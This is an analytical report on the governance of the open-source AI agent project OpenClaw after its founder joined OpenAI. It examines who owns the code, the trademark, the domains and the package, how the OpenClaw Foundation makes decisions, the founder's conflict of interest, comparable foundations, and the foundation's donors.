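Fortune reported on 19 February that the move "has drawn controversy", and said OpenClaw had become a philosophical challenge to the AI status quo. For people who valued it for that reason, its founder joining one of the largest AI companies was a disappointment even if OpenAI kept every promise.

The most common question was whether OpenClaw would stay open. VentureBeat raised it and thought the community's scepticism understandable, because OpenAI was in litigation over its own change from a non-profit to a for-profit business. Geeky Gadgets wondered whether OpenAI would keep the project open or adopt a "more centralized development model", and suggested that developers might fork it in response.

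The MIT licence keeps the code already released open, but it also allows anyone, including OpenAI, to build a closed product from it. OpenClaw could therefore remain open while most people use a closed version. Steinberger had raised something like this himself when he mentioned Chrome and Chromium.

Battelle asked how long OpenClaw would stay open. He noted that OpenAI had once promised to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and he compared OpenClaw to earlier technologies, from home-brew computers to web browsers and app stores, that tinkerers started and large corporations came to control. His description of OpenClaw as already an "independent foundation" was premature, since three weeks earlier Morin had still been working out how to govern it.

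His comparison with OpenAI is a fair warning that an organisation can abandon its founding ideals when it needs money. But it doesn't fully apply to OpenClaw, because the people who changed OpenAI were running it, while OpenAI would need the cooperation of the foundation's board to change OpenClaw's foundation in the same way. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on how much influence OpenAI has over that board.

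In February and March, outsiders could not judge how strong that hold would be. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI "may have influence" over the project's direction. The foundation was supposed to protect OpenClaw from OpenAI, Steinberger's employer, but the announcements left open whether OpenAI would have a seat on the foundation's board and whether the board could overrule Steinberger. It was also unclear who would lead the project if he left, or if he stayed at OpenAI and lost interest.

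Battelle quoted a more hopeful view from the technology writer Om Malik, who had written a week earlier that with OpenClaw the intelligence "lives on your machine. You own it." Malik was right about an individual user's copy, which OpenAI cannot take back. But Battelle was worried about the main version, from which nearly all those copies get their updates. Users who fully control their own copies may still have no say in what those updates contain.

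### Ownership, control and influence

Much of the argument goes wrong because people use evidence for one kind of power to prove another. Suppose OpenAI wanted OpenClaw to offer OpenAI's model first to every new user. If OpenAI owned the project, it could order the change. If it controlled the project without owning it, it could make the change through people who answered to it, even if other maintainers objected. If it had only influence, it would have to persuade the maintainers, perhaps by offering engineers or free computing, and they could still refuse.

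To show that OpenAI legally owns OpenClaw, someone would need a purchase agreement, a trademark registration in OpenAI's name, or a record that OpenAI holds the domains or the GitHub account. Steinberger's employment contract would also matter if it assigned rights in the project to OpenAI. A newspaper's use of the word "acquired" is not evidence of any of these.

Control depends on who can make final decisions about the project. Employing the founder makes control by OpenAI possible, but does not show that OpenAI has exercised it. The relevant evidence is the foundation's rules for appointing and removing directors, the list of people who can accept changes to the code, and any agreement that lets OpenAI direct how Steinberger uses his authority. The most convincing proof would be a dispute in which OpenAI got what it wanted despite opposition from the other maintainers. A case in which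 Steinberger or the board refused something OpenAI wanted would be strong evidence against control.

OpenAI almost certainly has some influence over OpenClaw, because it employs the project's leader and is one of its sponsors. Judging how much would require comparing OpenAI's contributions with those of other supporters and looking for decisions that favoured its models without a good technical reason. It would also require comparing OpenClaw before and after February 2026, because a preference for OpenAI's technology might simply be Steinberger's own. He was already calling himself Codex's biggest unpaid advertiser before he took the job.

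## Who owns the code, the name and the domains

The important parts of OpenClaw could have different owners: the copyright in the code, the trademark, the domain names, the project's GitHub organisation, the package that users install, and ClawHub, a directory of skills (add-ons that let the agent do new tasks). OpenAI probably owns the copyright in some of the code because it employs Steinberger, but other contributors' employers probably own some too. No public record shows that OpenAI owns any of the other parts.

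Whether the foundation owns OpenClaw is less clear than its launch suggested. In February, Willison understood that ownership would pass to the foundation. But in the launch statement on OpenClaw's website, Morin and Steinberger promised only to "steward" the project and keep it under the MIT licence. Stewarding a project does not require owning it, and they did not say who holds the copyright, the trademark or the domains.

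| Asset | Before 15 February 2026 | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the code | Steinberger and about 600 contributors, or their employers | A larger group of the same kind; a notice in the code names the foundation |
| Trademark | Amantus Machina GmbH, probably Steinberger's company, had applied for it | No sign of a transfer |
| Domain names | Steinberger, who bought domains for the new name in January | The foundation uses the main site; no sign of a transfer |
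| GitHub organisation | Steinberger led the project there | The foundation develops the code there; the administrators' names are not public |
| npm package | The project published it | The project still publishes it; no sign of a transfer |
| ClawHub | The project ran it | The project still runs it; no sign of a transfer |

### Copyright in the code

Copyright in code belongs at first to the person who wrote it, or to their employer if writing it was part of their job. Contributing the code to a project does not change that. Hundreds of people had contributed to OpenClaw when Steinberger joined OpenAI, and hundreds more have since, so the copyright has many owners.

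Some projects ask each contributor to sign a contributor licence agreement, which gives the project's owner wide rights over the contribution. Others ask contributors to assign their copyright to the owner. OpenClaw does not appear to require either. Under GitHub's standard terms, people who add code to a repository license it under that repository's licence, so OpenClaw's contributors keep their copyright and give everyone, including the foundation and OpenAI, the same permissions under the MIT licence.

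By August, OpenClaw's README, the introductory file in the code repository, ended with the line "MIT © OpenClaw Foundation". A notice like this cannot transfer copyright, even though it appears to claim ownership of everything. US law requires a document signed by the owner, and neither Steinberger nor the foundation has published one. Austrian law may apply to the code Steinberger wrote before he joined OpenAI. If it does, he could have granted exclusive rights to use that code but not transferred the copyright, because Austria does not let living authors do so.

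The foundation owns some of the code because its first employees included six engineers, and employers normally own what their staff write at work. Unless their contracts say otherwise, Red Hat and Tencent also normally own what their staff write for OpenClaw, and OpenAI owns what Steinberger writes as part of his job. This gives OpenAI very little power, because once it lets him publish his work under the MIT licence, everyone else has permission to use it too.

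Some of the code may have no owner. The US Copyright Office took the view in January 2025 that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of what an AI system generates. Steinberger builds OpenClaw with several coding agents at once and likes to call other people's submissions "prompt requests". In its README, the project welcomes AI-assisted changes and lists accounts named "claude" and "google-labs-jules[bot]" among its contributors. Any code that no human wrote or substantially reworked may have no copyright to buy or sell, but outsiders can't tell how much of the code that is.

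OpenClaw also includes libraries that other people wrote. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *Review Request*, a reviewer checking the software for inclusion in Fedora, a version of Linux, recorded components under at least six other licences.

OpenAI therefore could not have bought the whole copyright from Steinberger in February, because he owned only a share of it. That share was large, but everyone already had permission to use the code it covered.

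### What the MIT licence allows now and later

The MIT licence gives its permissions to "any person obtaining a copy" of the software. It has no end date and no clause for revoking those permissions. It also does not include the word "irrevocable", and lawyers have sometimes argued about whether an author could, in theory, revoke a free licence. In practice, an author who tried would face courts sympathetic to people who had relied on the licence, and could withdraw only their own contributions. The author also could not recall existing copies. By April, OpenClaw's GitHub page showed 73,120 forks, and many more people had the code on their own machines.

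The foundation could, however, release the next version of OpenClaw under stricter terms without asking the contributors, because the licence allows anyone to sublicense the code if they keep the original notice. Steinberger told Fridman that changing the licence would be hard with so many contributors. That is true of withdrawing the old terms from code they have already shared, but he was wrong if he meant that stricter terms on future releases would need their consent.

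This happened to Redis, a widely used database, which had many outside contributors and a licence about as permissive as MIT. In March 2024 the company behind it, also called Redis, put new versions under terms that restricted cloud providers from selling the software as a service. Within days, developers started a fork called Valkey from the last open version, with support from Amazon and Google.

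Elastic had done much the same with the search engine Elasticsearch in 2021, and Amazon responded with a fork called OpenSearch. In 2023 HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers. The old licence required changed files to stay under the same terms, so HashiCorp relied on agreements its contributors had signed to make the change. Opponents forked Terraform as OpenTofu. In all three cases the old code stayed open, but the company kept the name and the fork needed a new one. Elastic and Redis later added an open-source licence as an option again.

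All three companies had investors and wanted to stop cloud providers from profiting from their work. A charity has no shareholders pressing for that. US tax law also forbids a charity to operate for the private benefit of a donor, so the foundation could lose its tax exemption if it closed the code to suit OpenAI. The foundation has also publicly promised to keep the MIT licence, so a reversal would be embarrassing.

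Still, tax law does not require a software charity to use the MIT licence, and a foundation short of money might want to charge large companies. The foundation's board could break the promise unless its own rules prevent it, and the launch statement mentions no such rule.

The charity also cannot stop OpenAI from building a closed product on the code and drawing users away from OpenClaw. This seems a more realistic danger than the foundation changing the licence, and OpenAI would not need to own or control anything to do it.

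### The trademark

A trademark owner can stop others from offering similar software under the same name. The MIT licence does not cover the name, so whoever holds the mark keeps this right.

The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/010*, published on 6 March 2026, has the clearest record. Amantus Machina GmbH applied on 13 February to register "OPENCLAW" and "OpenClaw" for software and AI services. It claimed priority from an Austrian application dated 29 January, so the UK application counts as if filed on that earlier date. Publication opened a period for objections but did not register the mark.

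The Austrian filing date suggests that the company belongs to Steinberger or was acting for him. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, showed from the code's history that the README changed from Moltbot to OpenClaw at 3.15 am Austrian time on 30 January. Steinberger had kept the new name secret until then, so a stranger would have needed a leak or a lucky guess to file the day before. In addition, VibeTunnel, an earlier program that Steinberger helped write, is on GitHub under an account named "amantus-ai". This is good circumstantial evidence, but a company register would settle the matter.

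The trademark application shows that OpenAI was not the applicant two days before the February announcements, but it doesn't show that the foundation holds the mark now. No transfer is publicly known. If Amantus Machina still holds the mark and Steinberger controls the company, an OpenAI employee personally controls the right to the name. That would weaken Morin's assurance that the foundation will protect the project wherever Steinberger works. In a dispute with Steinberger, the foundation could keep the code but might lose the right to call it OpenClaw.

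The mark is unlikely to give anyone control of the word "claw" alone. Willison noted on 21 February that people were starting to use "claw" for the category of personal agents, after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it that way. Smaller programs called NanoClaw, ZeroClaw and PicoClaw already existed.

### Domains, accounts and the package name

Steinberger bought domains when he renamed the project in January. OpenClaw now uses openclaw.ai for its website and documentation, and an address at openclaw.org for enquiries. A supporter, Adam Doppelt, is thanked in the README for another domain, lobster.bot. The foundation published its launch statement on openclaw.ai, so it can evidently use the site, but this doesn't show who registered the domain. The foundation has not announced a transfer.

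The README's recommended installation command downloads a script from openclaw.ai and runs it immediately, so anyone who controls that domain could change what new users install.

The code sits in a GitHub organisation, a shared account that several people can administer. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded it there on 30 January, so Steinberger did not have to move it when he joined OpenAI. By April the organisation had 24 public repositories, including the documentation, the website and ClawHub. Its administrators can remove maintainers, transfer the code or delete it, but GitHub does not show the public who they are. According to the README, the OpenClaw Foundation now develops the software, but an administrator could still be someone outside the foundation.

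Many users install OpenClaw through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, where the name "openclaw" can refer to only one package. Whoever controls the accounts that can publish it decides what those users receive. A file in the package, OpenClaw's *Credits*, lists Steinberger as creator and MIT as the licence but names no company or charity as owner.

ClawHub contains both the project's property and other people's. Its software is MIT-licensed and sits in the GitHub organisation, while skill authors keep whatever rights they have in their skills. OpenClaw's *API and trust* forbids publishers from reposting someone else's skill, documentation or brand assets without permission.

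The foundation may not have held everything in its own name by late summer. OpenClaw's terms of service for its Discord bots (2026), effective 20 August, list "the OpenClaw project" as the operator, and maintainers run the bots. The terms do not name the foundation or any company as the operator. Some of the data sits on machines that individual maintainers operate. An informal project cannot own a server or sign a contract, so some person or organisation must be doing so for it. The foundation had been public for six weeks by then. The omission may be only untidy drafting, but it is a reason not to assume that the launch transferred every asset.

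### Has the foundation won .claw?

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Foundation wins ICANN application for .claw top-level domain* (2026) reported on 9 October that the foundation had secured .claw, an internet address ending like .com or .org. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, decides who may run such endings. ClawBeat labels the item as AI-generated and cites a post by Steinberger on X as its source.

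The foundation cannot have won .claw by then. ICANN had revealed the applications only two days earlier, on 7 October, according to its *2026 Round News* (2026). CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* explained the same day that publication did not mean approval. On 18 November, CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) reported that ICANN still had 1,610 applications in progress and had not put any new endings into operation. Steinberger's post was probably about an application, which the AI-written summary wrongly described as a win.

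The objection period runs until 16 March 2027. ICANN must also evaluate the ending and the applicant, and if several applicants want the same ending, an auction is the last resort. The successful applicant must then sign a registry agreement. ClawBeat is therefore also wrong to advise that developers "can now register" .claw addresses.

If the foundation gets .claw, it will decide who may use addresses such as agent.claw. The operator of a domain ending can block some names and reserve others for itself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *new gtld program 2026 application process and considerations for brand protection*. This control could become valuable if people keep calling all such agents claws. Operating .claw would not give the foundation openclaw.ai, the trademark or any rights in the code.

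OpenAI has applied for 15 domain endings, including .codex and .agent but not .claw, according to CircleID. That count leaves out fallback choices, so it does not completely rule out an interest in .claw. Still, the known applications fit the other evidence that OpenAI has not tried to acquire the project's name.

### If a group forked OpenClaw tomorrow

Developers who distrust OpenAI could leave and take the code with them. They could copy the whole repository in minutes, including the record of who wrote each part and when, which ran to 80,789 commits in one copy from August. They could also take the documentation and ClawHub's software, both of which GitHub listed under the MIT licence in April. GitHub showed no licence for the website's code, so building a new site would be safer. The developers would have to keep the copyright notices, including those for other people's libraries.

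People have already made such copies. CEF-AI's *Tazz*, on GitHub, has 12,073 commits, and its README still opens with OpenClaw's name and lobster. A serious fork would have to replace that branding, as Valkey did when it forked Redis and OpenTofu did when it forked Terraform.

The group could not take openclaw.ai, the npm package name or the official GitHub and Discord accounts, and it could not redirect anyone's updates. The documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) includes a guide to automatic updates, and existing installations would keep receiving them from the official project. New users following the standard instructions would also get the official version, and in July the foundation put growth at 4.5 million new "claws" a week. The fork would therefore have to persuade people to switch one at a time.

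Switching need not be difficult for them, because OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files on the user's machine, and a fork that began with the same code could read those files without conversion. OpenClaw offers guides for people moving to it from Claude and from a rival agent, Hermes.

Security would be harder for a new group. Tencent's internal security team can share vulnerabilities directly with OpenClaw's maintainers, and the new group would have to build such relationships from nothing. Until then, it would often learn of a flaw only when the official project published a fix, which it could copy as long as OpenClaw kept the MIT licence. But developers who had left because they distrusted OpenAI would then rely for security fixes on a project that an OpenAI employee still leads.

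## How the foundation was set up and who makes its decisions

The OpenClaw Foundation raises money and employs people, while Peter Steinberger decides what the software does. He had that authority before the foundation existed and before OpenAI hired him.

### From a suggestion to a charity

Dave Morin remembers suggesting a foundation to Steinberger in January 2026. After the February announcements, the two set it up, and Morin became the first board member from outside the project. He was still working out the foundation's rules when he appeared on This Week in Startups in early March.

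In early April, Morin announced that the foundation was live and looking for engineers. He also wanted other "high agency" people and asked them to message him directly, according to *OpenClaw Foundation Starts Hiring*, a newsletter issue from MyClaw, which sells hosted versions of OpenClaw. But when Steinberger spoke at a conference in Europe that month, he said the foundation was almost operational and American banks were holding it up, according to the notes on his talk in *OpenClaw Foundation*. He found the banks "slow and very confused when you're not American".

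Both accounts can be true, because a foundation can legally exist, and even recruit, before it can pay anyone. In the US, founders create a non-profit corporation by filing papers with a state, which may take only a few days. They apply separately to the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, for charitable status. They also need a bank account, and banks must check the identity of whoever controls it, which tends to take longer for a foreigner.

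MyClaw, which has a product to sell, argued that the hiring "basically shuts down" the idea that OpenAI controls OpenClaw, because nobody recruits staff for a shell organisation. This argument is weak. Hiring engineers shows that a foundation does real work, but a sponsor can still steer it.

Before it had paid staff, the project depended on volunteers. The Information's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* described them trying to keep up with demand while the project faced a choice between staying an experiment and becoming something companies could rely on. By late May some maintainers had moved to the foundation. OpenClaw's (2026) daily activity report for 25 May lists Vincent Koc, Dallin Romney and Gideon Adegbesan under the foundation, and all three were among its full-time staff at the launch.

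Morin and Steinberger launched the foundation publicly on 8 July. In the launch statement, OpenClaw named ten full-time employees. Koc is chief architect, and the other engineers are Romney, Adegbesan, Josh Avant, Patrick Erichsen and Jason Sy. Jen Vescio handles partnerships, Matt Jasie finance, Hannes Rudolph community and Kelly Pike recruitment. The list doesn't include an executive director, who usually runs a charity day to day, and the two founders did not say whom the staff report to. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), Koc was still chief architect when The New Stack interviewed him in late November.

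### Legal form and board

In the launch statement, Morin and Steinberger called OpenClaw "officially a 501(c)(3)". They did not say in which state or when they had incorporated the foundation, or when the IRS had recognised it as a charity. Official records should supply all three. State corporate registers are public, and the IRS has an online search tool for checking a charity's status and usually downloading its determination letter, which recognises the exemption and gives the date it runs from. For a charity that applies promptly, this is normally the date of incorporation. The foundation had probably become a legal entity some months before the July launch announcement.

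Since Morin was the first outsider on the board, it presumably had at least one insider already. Steinberger is the obvious candidate because he co-signed the launch statement, but the statement doesn't list the directors. The board's size is hard to infer from the law, since many states require a charity to have at least three directors while Delaware and California accept one. The size matters because Steinberger, if he is a director, could block any decision on a board of two but would need allies on a board of seven.

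Morin does not work for OpenAI, so he has the kind of independence that matters most to users. But he has his own interests as an investor, and one of the foundation's donors, Offline Holdings, seems from its name to be connected to his firm, Offline Ventures.

If the foundation applied for the contested .claw domain ending in its own name, its application should list its directors at the time. ICANN's *New gTLD Program Applicant Guidebook* requires applicants to identify their directors and officers, and ICANN publishes their names and positions.

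Unofficial web pages, including the one that in February described a board of seven to nine members, are a poor substitute for these records. Sparkco describes a "separation of powers" at the foundation, an Ethics Committee that enforces a conflict-of-interest policy, and an annual report to the community. The launch statement supports none of this, and Sparkco's description reads like a template for a well-run charity. PromptLayer's glossary entry, also titled *OpenClaw Foundation*, calls the foundation "community-governed", which is hard to reconcile with Steinberger making the decisions.

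Some press coverage of the launch also mentioned a charter and a technical steering committee. Morin and Steinberger mentioned neither in their statement, and a steering committee with real authority would not fit well with what they wrote. Both may still exist, since a journalist could have learned of them from the founders.

### Who decides what

Morin and Steinberger wrote in the launch statement that Steinberger "keeps making the calls", and added "especially the technical ones", which suggests that he makes non-technical decisions too. They gave the foundation the job of providing good governance and stable funding and paying the people who keep the project running.

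Steinberger's title on the project's list of maintainers is "Benevolent Dictator", a half-joking term among programmers for a founder who has the last word. According to the file history (OpenClaw, 2026), the title dates from 10 February, a few days before he announced that he was joining OpenAI. It was still there in March. His authority over the project therefore did not come from OpenAI, and he kept it after joining the company.

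The March version of OpenClaw's contributor rules listed 22 other maintainers, each with an area such as Telegram, the iPhone app or security. Applicants must send an email, written without AI, with links to previous work and an estimate of the time they can give. The existing team adds people "slowly and deliberately", and the rules include no elections, terms of office or procedure for removing anyone.

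In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Koc recalled that Steinberger had ignored him at first, "so I was like, how else can I get his attention? Security." Getting that attention seems to have helped Koc, who is now the foundation's most senior engineer. The launch statement implies that Steinberger would have the final say if the two disagreed about the software's design.

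For everyday work, OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook* lists the changes that maintainers should discuss with each other. They include very large changes (roughly 30 files or 5,000 lines of code), adding or removing a plugin, and any change to onboarding, the steps a new user follows to set up the agent. Onboarding affects which models new users see first, so maintainers ought to discuss any attempt to favour OpenAI there. The list does not cover who decides if they disagree, but presumably Steinberger does.

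Forty-five people, including Morin, had maintainer access, which let them change the code, according to the activity report for 25 May on what appears to be a copy of the project's own reporting site. Besides Steinberger, they included at least two OpenAI employees, Kevin Lin and Nik Pash; Pash looked after the integration with Codex. At least three maintainers worked for Microsoft, two each for Atlassian and Tencent, and one for Red Hat. Others had unrelated jobs, and one was involved with a regenerative farm.

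GitHub does not name the administrators, but the report marks Steinberger as one. In its report for 23 May, OpenClaw marked a second, a maintainer known as Shadow. Shadow also ran the project's Discord server, where an administrator has the final say over four teams of community staff, according to the rules copied on Ecosyste.ms. A second administrator could still run the repositories if Steinberger left or lost his account.

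Steinberger also did most of the work on 25 May, with 240 of 373 commits and 148 of 242 proposed changes, according to the report. Koc came next with 67 commits, while Lin and Pash had three between them. The proportions will vary, since this was only one day and a public holiday in the US. But the figures fit the claim in the notes on Steinberger's April talk that OpenAI deliberately limits its contributions. On this evidence, OpenAI is connected to the code almost entirely through Steinberger.

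### Steinberger's conflict of interest

Suppose Anthropic releases a new way for agents to use Claude, and OpenAI releases a competing one for its own models in the same week. OpenClaw's maintainers have time to support only one properly before the next release. Steinberger, who draws a salary from OpenAI, would decide which. Even if he had good technical reasons for choosing OpenAI's, the choice would look suspect.

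The foundation's board would normally act as a check on Steinberger, but directors who overruled him would risk offending OpenAI, a major donor that helps fund their staff. They also have little power over him, since OpenAI pays his salary. They could ask the other administrator to remove his access to the code, but many maintainers might side with him, and the company that applied for the OpenClaw trademark is probably his.

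Morin and Steinberger gave no rule in the launch statement for what Steinberger should do when his employer's interests and the project's differ. The commitment they reported from OpenAI also leaves this open.

If Steinberger is a director, charity law gives him a duty of loyalty, so he must put the foundation's interests ahead of his employer's when he acts for the foundation. The IRS does not require charities to have a conflict-of-interest policy, but it publishes a sample that many adopt. Under the sample policy, a director with a financial interest in a deal must disclose that interest and leave the meeting while the others discuss the deal and vote. This would apply to Steinberger if the foundation were considering a contract with OpenAI.

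Even if the foundation had adopted this kind of policy word for word, it would not cover most of the decisions that people worry about, because accepting a change to the code is not a deal between the foundation and anyone else. A more useful rule would give someone from outside OpenAI the final say on changes that affect how OpenAI's models compete with others.

The programming language Python had a similar problem. Its creator, Guido van Rossum, was the original "benevolent dictator for life", and he worked for Google and then Dropbox while he led the project. He gave up the role in 2018 because an argument over a new feature had worn him out. Python's core developers replaced him with an elected council of five, at most two of whom may work for the same employer. Van Rossum's jobs caused less worry than Steinberger's does, since Google and Dropbox used Python but were not competing to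 have their products connected to it.

OpenAI's staff were a small minority of the people with maintainer access in May, so OpenClaw would meet a limit like Python's if it counted everyone with that access. But such a limit would not help much while one person can overrule the rest. The May report also lists Steinberger under the foundation rather than OpenAI, which makes the conflict harder to spot. The launch statement does not list him among the full-time staff, so the label probably describes his role rather than who pays him.

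### The four councils

Morin and Steinberger did not explain what the foundation's four councils do, but most of the names suggest their subjects. Agent identity concerns how a website or another agent can tell which agent it is dealing with and whom that agent acts for. Evaluations test how well a model or agent performs. Enterprise deployment covers the needs of large companies, such as audit logs and limits on what an agent can access. "Agent profiles" is vaguer and may mean a standard way of describing an agent and its permissions.

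Some of this work probably began before the councils existed. MyClaw mentioned early coordination on evaluations in April, and the launch statement credits Atlassian and other companies with work on auditability and identity. Companies that have already done the work have a reason to want a say in the resulting standards.

The evaluations council could matter a great deal to OpenAI's rivals. If OpenClaw comes to recommend models based on shared tests, whoever designs the tests will affect which model does best. But the launch statement doesn't list members or chairs for any of the councils, or mention them having any power over the code. Steinberger is free to ignore their advice unless the foundation has given them such power.

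### Three other ways to divide power

The Apache Software Foundation, a charity that looks after several hundred projects, separates funding from decision-making. Only individuals can be members, and they elect a nine-person board each year. Companies that sponsor Apache don't get a board seat. A committee runs each project, and its members are supposed to act for themselves, not their employers. Any committee member can veto a code change by giving a sound technical reason. Apache does not allow a project to have a "benevolent dictator", a leader with the final say, and its board can replace the head of a committee.

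The Linux Foundation takes almost the opposite approach to money. In December 2025 it started the Agentic AI Foundation to host tools that different companies' agents can share. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. The companies that pay most get seats on the governing board, which at the start included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The board controls the budget and admits new projects, but each project makes its own technical decisions.

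This arrangement gives OpenAI a formal vote, which OpenClaw's foundation may not do, but OpenAI's main rivals are also on the board and can object. Anthropic employees were leading the Model Context Protocol when it moved there, and they kept the power to overrule other maintainers. So Steinberger is not the only person to lead a shared project while working for one of the laboratories. But as far as its named partners show, OpenClaw lacks a board where competing laboratories can watch him.

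Apache's refusal to sell board seats is closer to the norm. *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?* (Robertson, 2026) found that only two of nine open-source foundations reserve board seats for sponsors. If OpenAI has no seat on the board of OpenClaw's foundation, that would be ordinary practice and would not deserve much credit as a special protection.

The notes on Steinberger's April talk name a different organizational model, Ghostty, a terminal program by HashiCorp co-founder Mitchell Hashimoto. Ghostty became a non-profit project in December 2025. Hashimoto placed it under an existing charity, Hack Club, instead of creating a separate foundation. Hack Club receives Ghostty's donations, keeps its accounts and oversees its spending, while Hashimoto kept the final say on technical matters.

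OpenClaw divides the work as Ghostty does, with a charity handling the money and the founder handling the code. It cannot have copied Ghostty's legal form, though, because its founders describe their foundation as a charity in its own right. The division may work well enough for Ghostty, which is a terminal program. But outsiders have much more reason to care who employs OpenClaw's leader, because OpenClaw chooses between competing suppliers of AI models.

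| Organisation | Who sits on the board | Who has the last word on code | How a leader can lose the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Software Foundation | Nine people whom individual members elect each year | Each project's committee | The board can replace a committee's head |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Mainly representatives of paying companies | Each project, under its own rules | Depends on the project's rules |
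| Ghostty | Hack Club's own board | Hashimoto | No election; Hack Club could end its sponsorship |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Morin and probably Steinberger; the launch statement has no full list | Steinberger | No procedure in the launch statement or the March contributor rules |

OpenClaw gives outsiders less recourse than Apache or the Agentic AI Foundation if its leader, Steinberger, starts to favour his employer. Apache's board could step in on a project, and members of the Agentic AI Foundation could at least raise the matter formally. OpenClaw's contributors would have to persuade Steinberger or his board, or fork the code.

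### What the foundation must disclose

Anyone can ask a US charity for its application for tax exemption, the supporting papers, and the IRS's determination letter. The application includes the articles of incorporation, a list of directors and officers, and any bylaws the charity had adopted. The IRS also asks applicants about conflict-of-interest policies. A charity must normally send copies within 30 days of a written request unless it has put the documents online.

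This duty begins once the IRS has recognised the charity. The OpenClaw Foundation said in July that it had 501(c)(3) status, so it should already be able to produce these papers. A reader could write to the foundation and ask for the bylaws, which normally set out how directors join and leave the board and so could show whether OpenAI can appoint one.

Charities also file an annual return, called Form 990, and must let the public see it. If the foundation's financial year ends in December, its first return is due on 17 May 2027, since the usual date of 15 May falls on a Saturday. It can get an automatic extension to 15 November. If its financial year ends in June, its first return would have been due in mid-November 2026, or in May 2027 with an extension.

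The foundation's IRS return will list its directors and what it pays them, and show whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It will also give the number of independent directors, but that number could mislead readers. The IRS bases independence mainly on whether a director gets money from the charity, and working for a donor does not by itself disqualify a director. If Steinberger is an unpaid director, the foundation could properly report him as independent.

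The return may not show what OpenAI gives, either, because most charities can remove donors' names from the public copy. It may also leave out Steinberger's OpenAI salary. The IRS asks charities about directors whom an outside organisation pays for their work at the charity, but it makes an exception when a company keeps paying an employee's normal salary while they work for the charity for free, as long as the company does not treat that salary as a donation.

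## Who funds the foundation

OpenAI gives money to the OpenClaw Foundation, but it isn't the largest donor. In the July launch statement on OpenClaw's website, Morin and Steinberger named four major donors: Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company, OpenAI and the University of Michigan, which they called the largest. They didn't say how much each gave, and none of the donors appears to have published an amount.

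If the university gave more than OpenAI, OpenAI gave less than half of the total. The foundation has ten full-time employees. If each costs $250,000 a year (a guess that includes taxes and benefits), its annual payroll is $2.5 million, which OpenAI or the university could easily pay alone.

### The other three donors

Offline Holdings probably belongs to Dave Morin and his wife, Brit. They are managing partners of Offline Ventures, according to The Information's *More or Less Podcast*. Axios' *Dave Morin's next act* (2020) described Offline Ventures at its launch as a fund for health and IT start-ups. No public document connects Offline Holdings to the couple, so this inference is based on the similar name and their role in setting up the foundation.

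AI Engineer identifies Morin as the foundation's chair, so if the link is real, the chair is also one of its major donors. Founders often pay a young charity's early bills, and their money at least doesn't come from an AI laboratory. But Morin also invests in companies that could gain from OpenClaw's success. On This Week in Startups, he praised Polsia, a company backed by his firm whose software coordinates agents to run small businesses.

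Lobster Computer Company is almost certainly the "Lobster Compute Company" named in the University of Michigan's *U-M launches Institute for Agentic Computing* (2026). The university's endowment is a founding investor in the new company, which aims to commercialise agentic computing and will spend part of its capital on supporting the OpenClaw community. It will also invest in companies built with OpenClaw, according to *ClawCon, Peter Steinberger quotes, Why I am excited, New Institute, etc* (2026), a blog post by Karthik Duraisamy, who helps to lead the institute. The company's directors and other investors are not public, and nothing published links it to the foundation's board.

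The four major donors may therefore amount to three sources of money: the Morins, OpenAI, and Michigan twice over.

Michigan, the largest donor, also announced an Institute for Agentic Computing on 16 April at ClawCon Michigan. The institute will do research, and the University of Michigan wrote that it would initially be "a central node for managing developers and maintainers" of OpenClaw, without explaining what that managing involves. Taken literally, this would involve the university in the project's daily work. Morin and Steinberger described the institute more mildly in July, as an academic home for OpenClaw and a hub for researchers.

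The University of Michigan has a large financial interest in OpenAI. Its endowment invested $20 million in the company before ChatGPT existed, and court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman list a target redemption value of $2 billion for the stake, The Next Web reported. The Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* gives the same figure as an estimate of what the stake will be worth when OpenAI goes public. That is exactly 100 times the investment, the same multiple at which OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns in 2019, so the figure may reflect the old cap more than a market price. Either way, the stake is probably worth far more than anything the university has given to OpenClaw.

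Fortune (2023) found that the University of Michigan's endowment had also invested in OpenAI's venture fund and had twice put money into Altman's venture firm, Hydrazine Capital. OpenAI gives the university research funding and computing power through NextGenAI, a $50 million programme for several institutions, according to the university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*.

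Michigan, the foundation's largest donor, is a poor counterweight to OpenAI because it would also stand to gain from a decision that helped OpenAI at OpenClaw's expense. That doesn't mean the university does what OpenAI wants, since it also profits, through Lobster, if companies built on OpenClaw do well, and so has a reason to want a healthy project.

### What OpenAI gives

OpenAI supports the foundation with a donation, free use of its models, a security tool, a team called Claw Labs, and Steinberger's working time. Only the donation gives the foundation's board money to spend, and its terms are unknown. Those terms matter almost as much as the amount, because the foundation could disagree with OpenAI and still keep a lump sum, but a donation that OpenAI decides whether to renew each year would give the board a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI.

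Morin and Steinberger wrote that OpenAI also "supports inference". Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and AI companies usually charge for it by the amount of text processed. Morin and Steinberger didn't specify whose use OpenAI covers, but it is presumably the project's own, because paying for millions of users would be very expensive. OpenClaw's developers use a lot of inference, partly because the project has built its own tools for automating development. Providing it free costs OpenAI less than it saves the project, because OpenAI pays only to run the models, while the project avoids the full price.

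Codex Security is an OpenAI agent that searches code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. OpenClaw needs the help because it receives so many security reports. But OpenAI also offers Codex Security to its customers, so lending it to OpenClaw costs OpenAI little and advertises the product.

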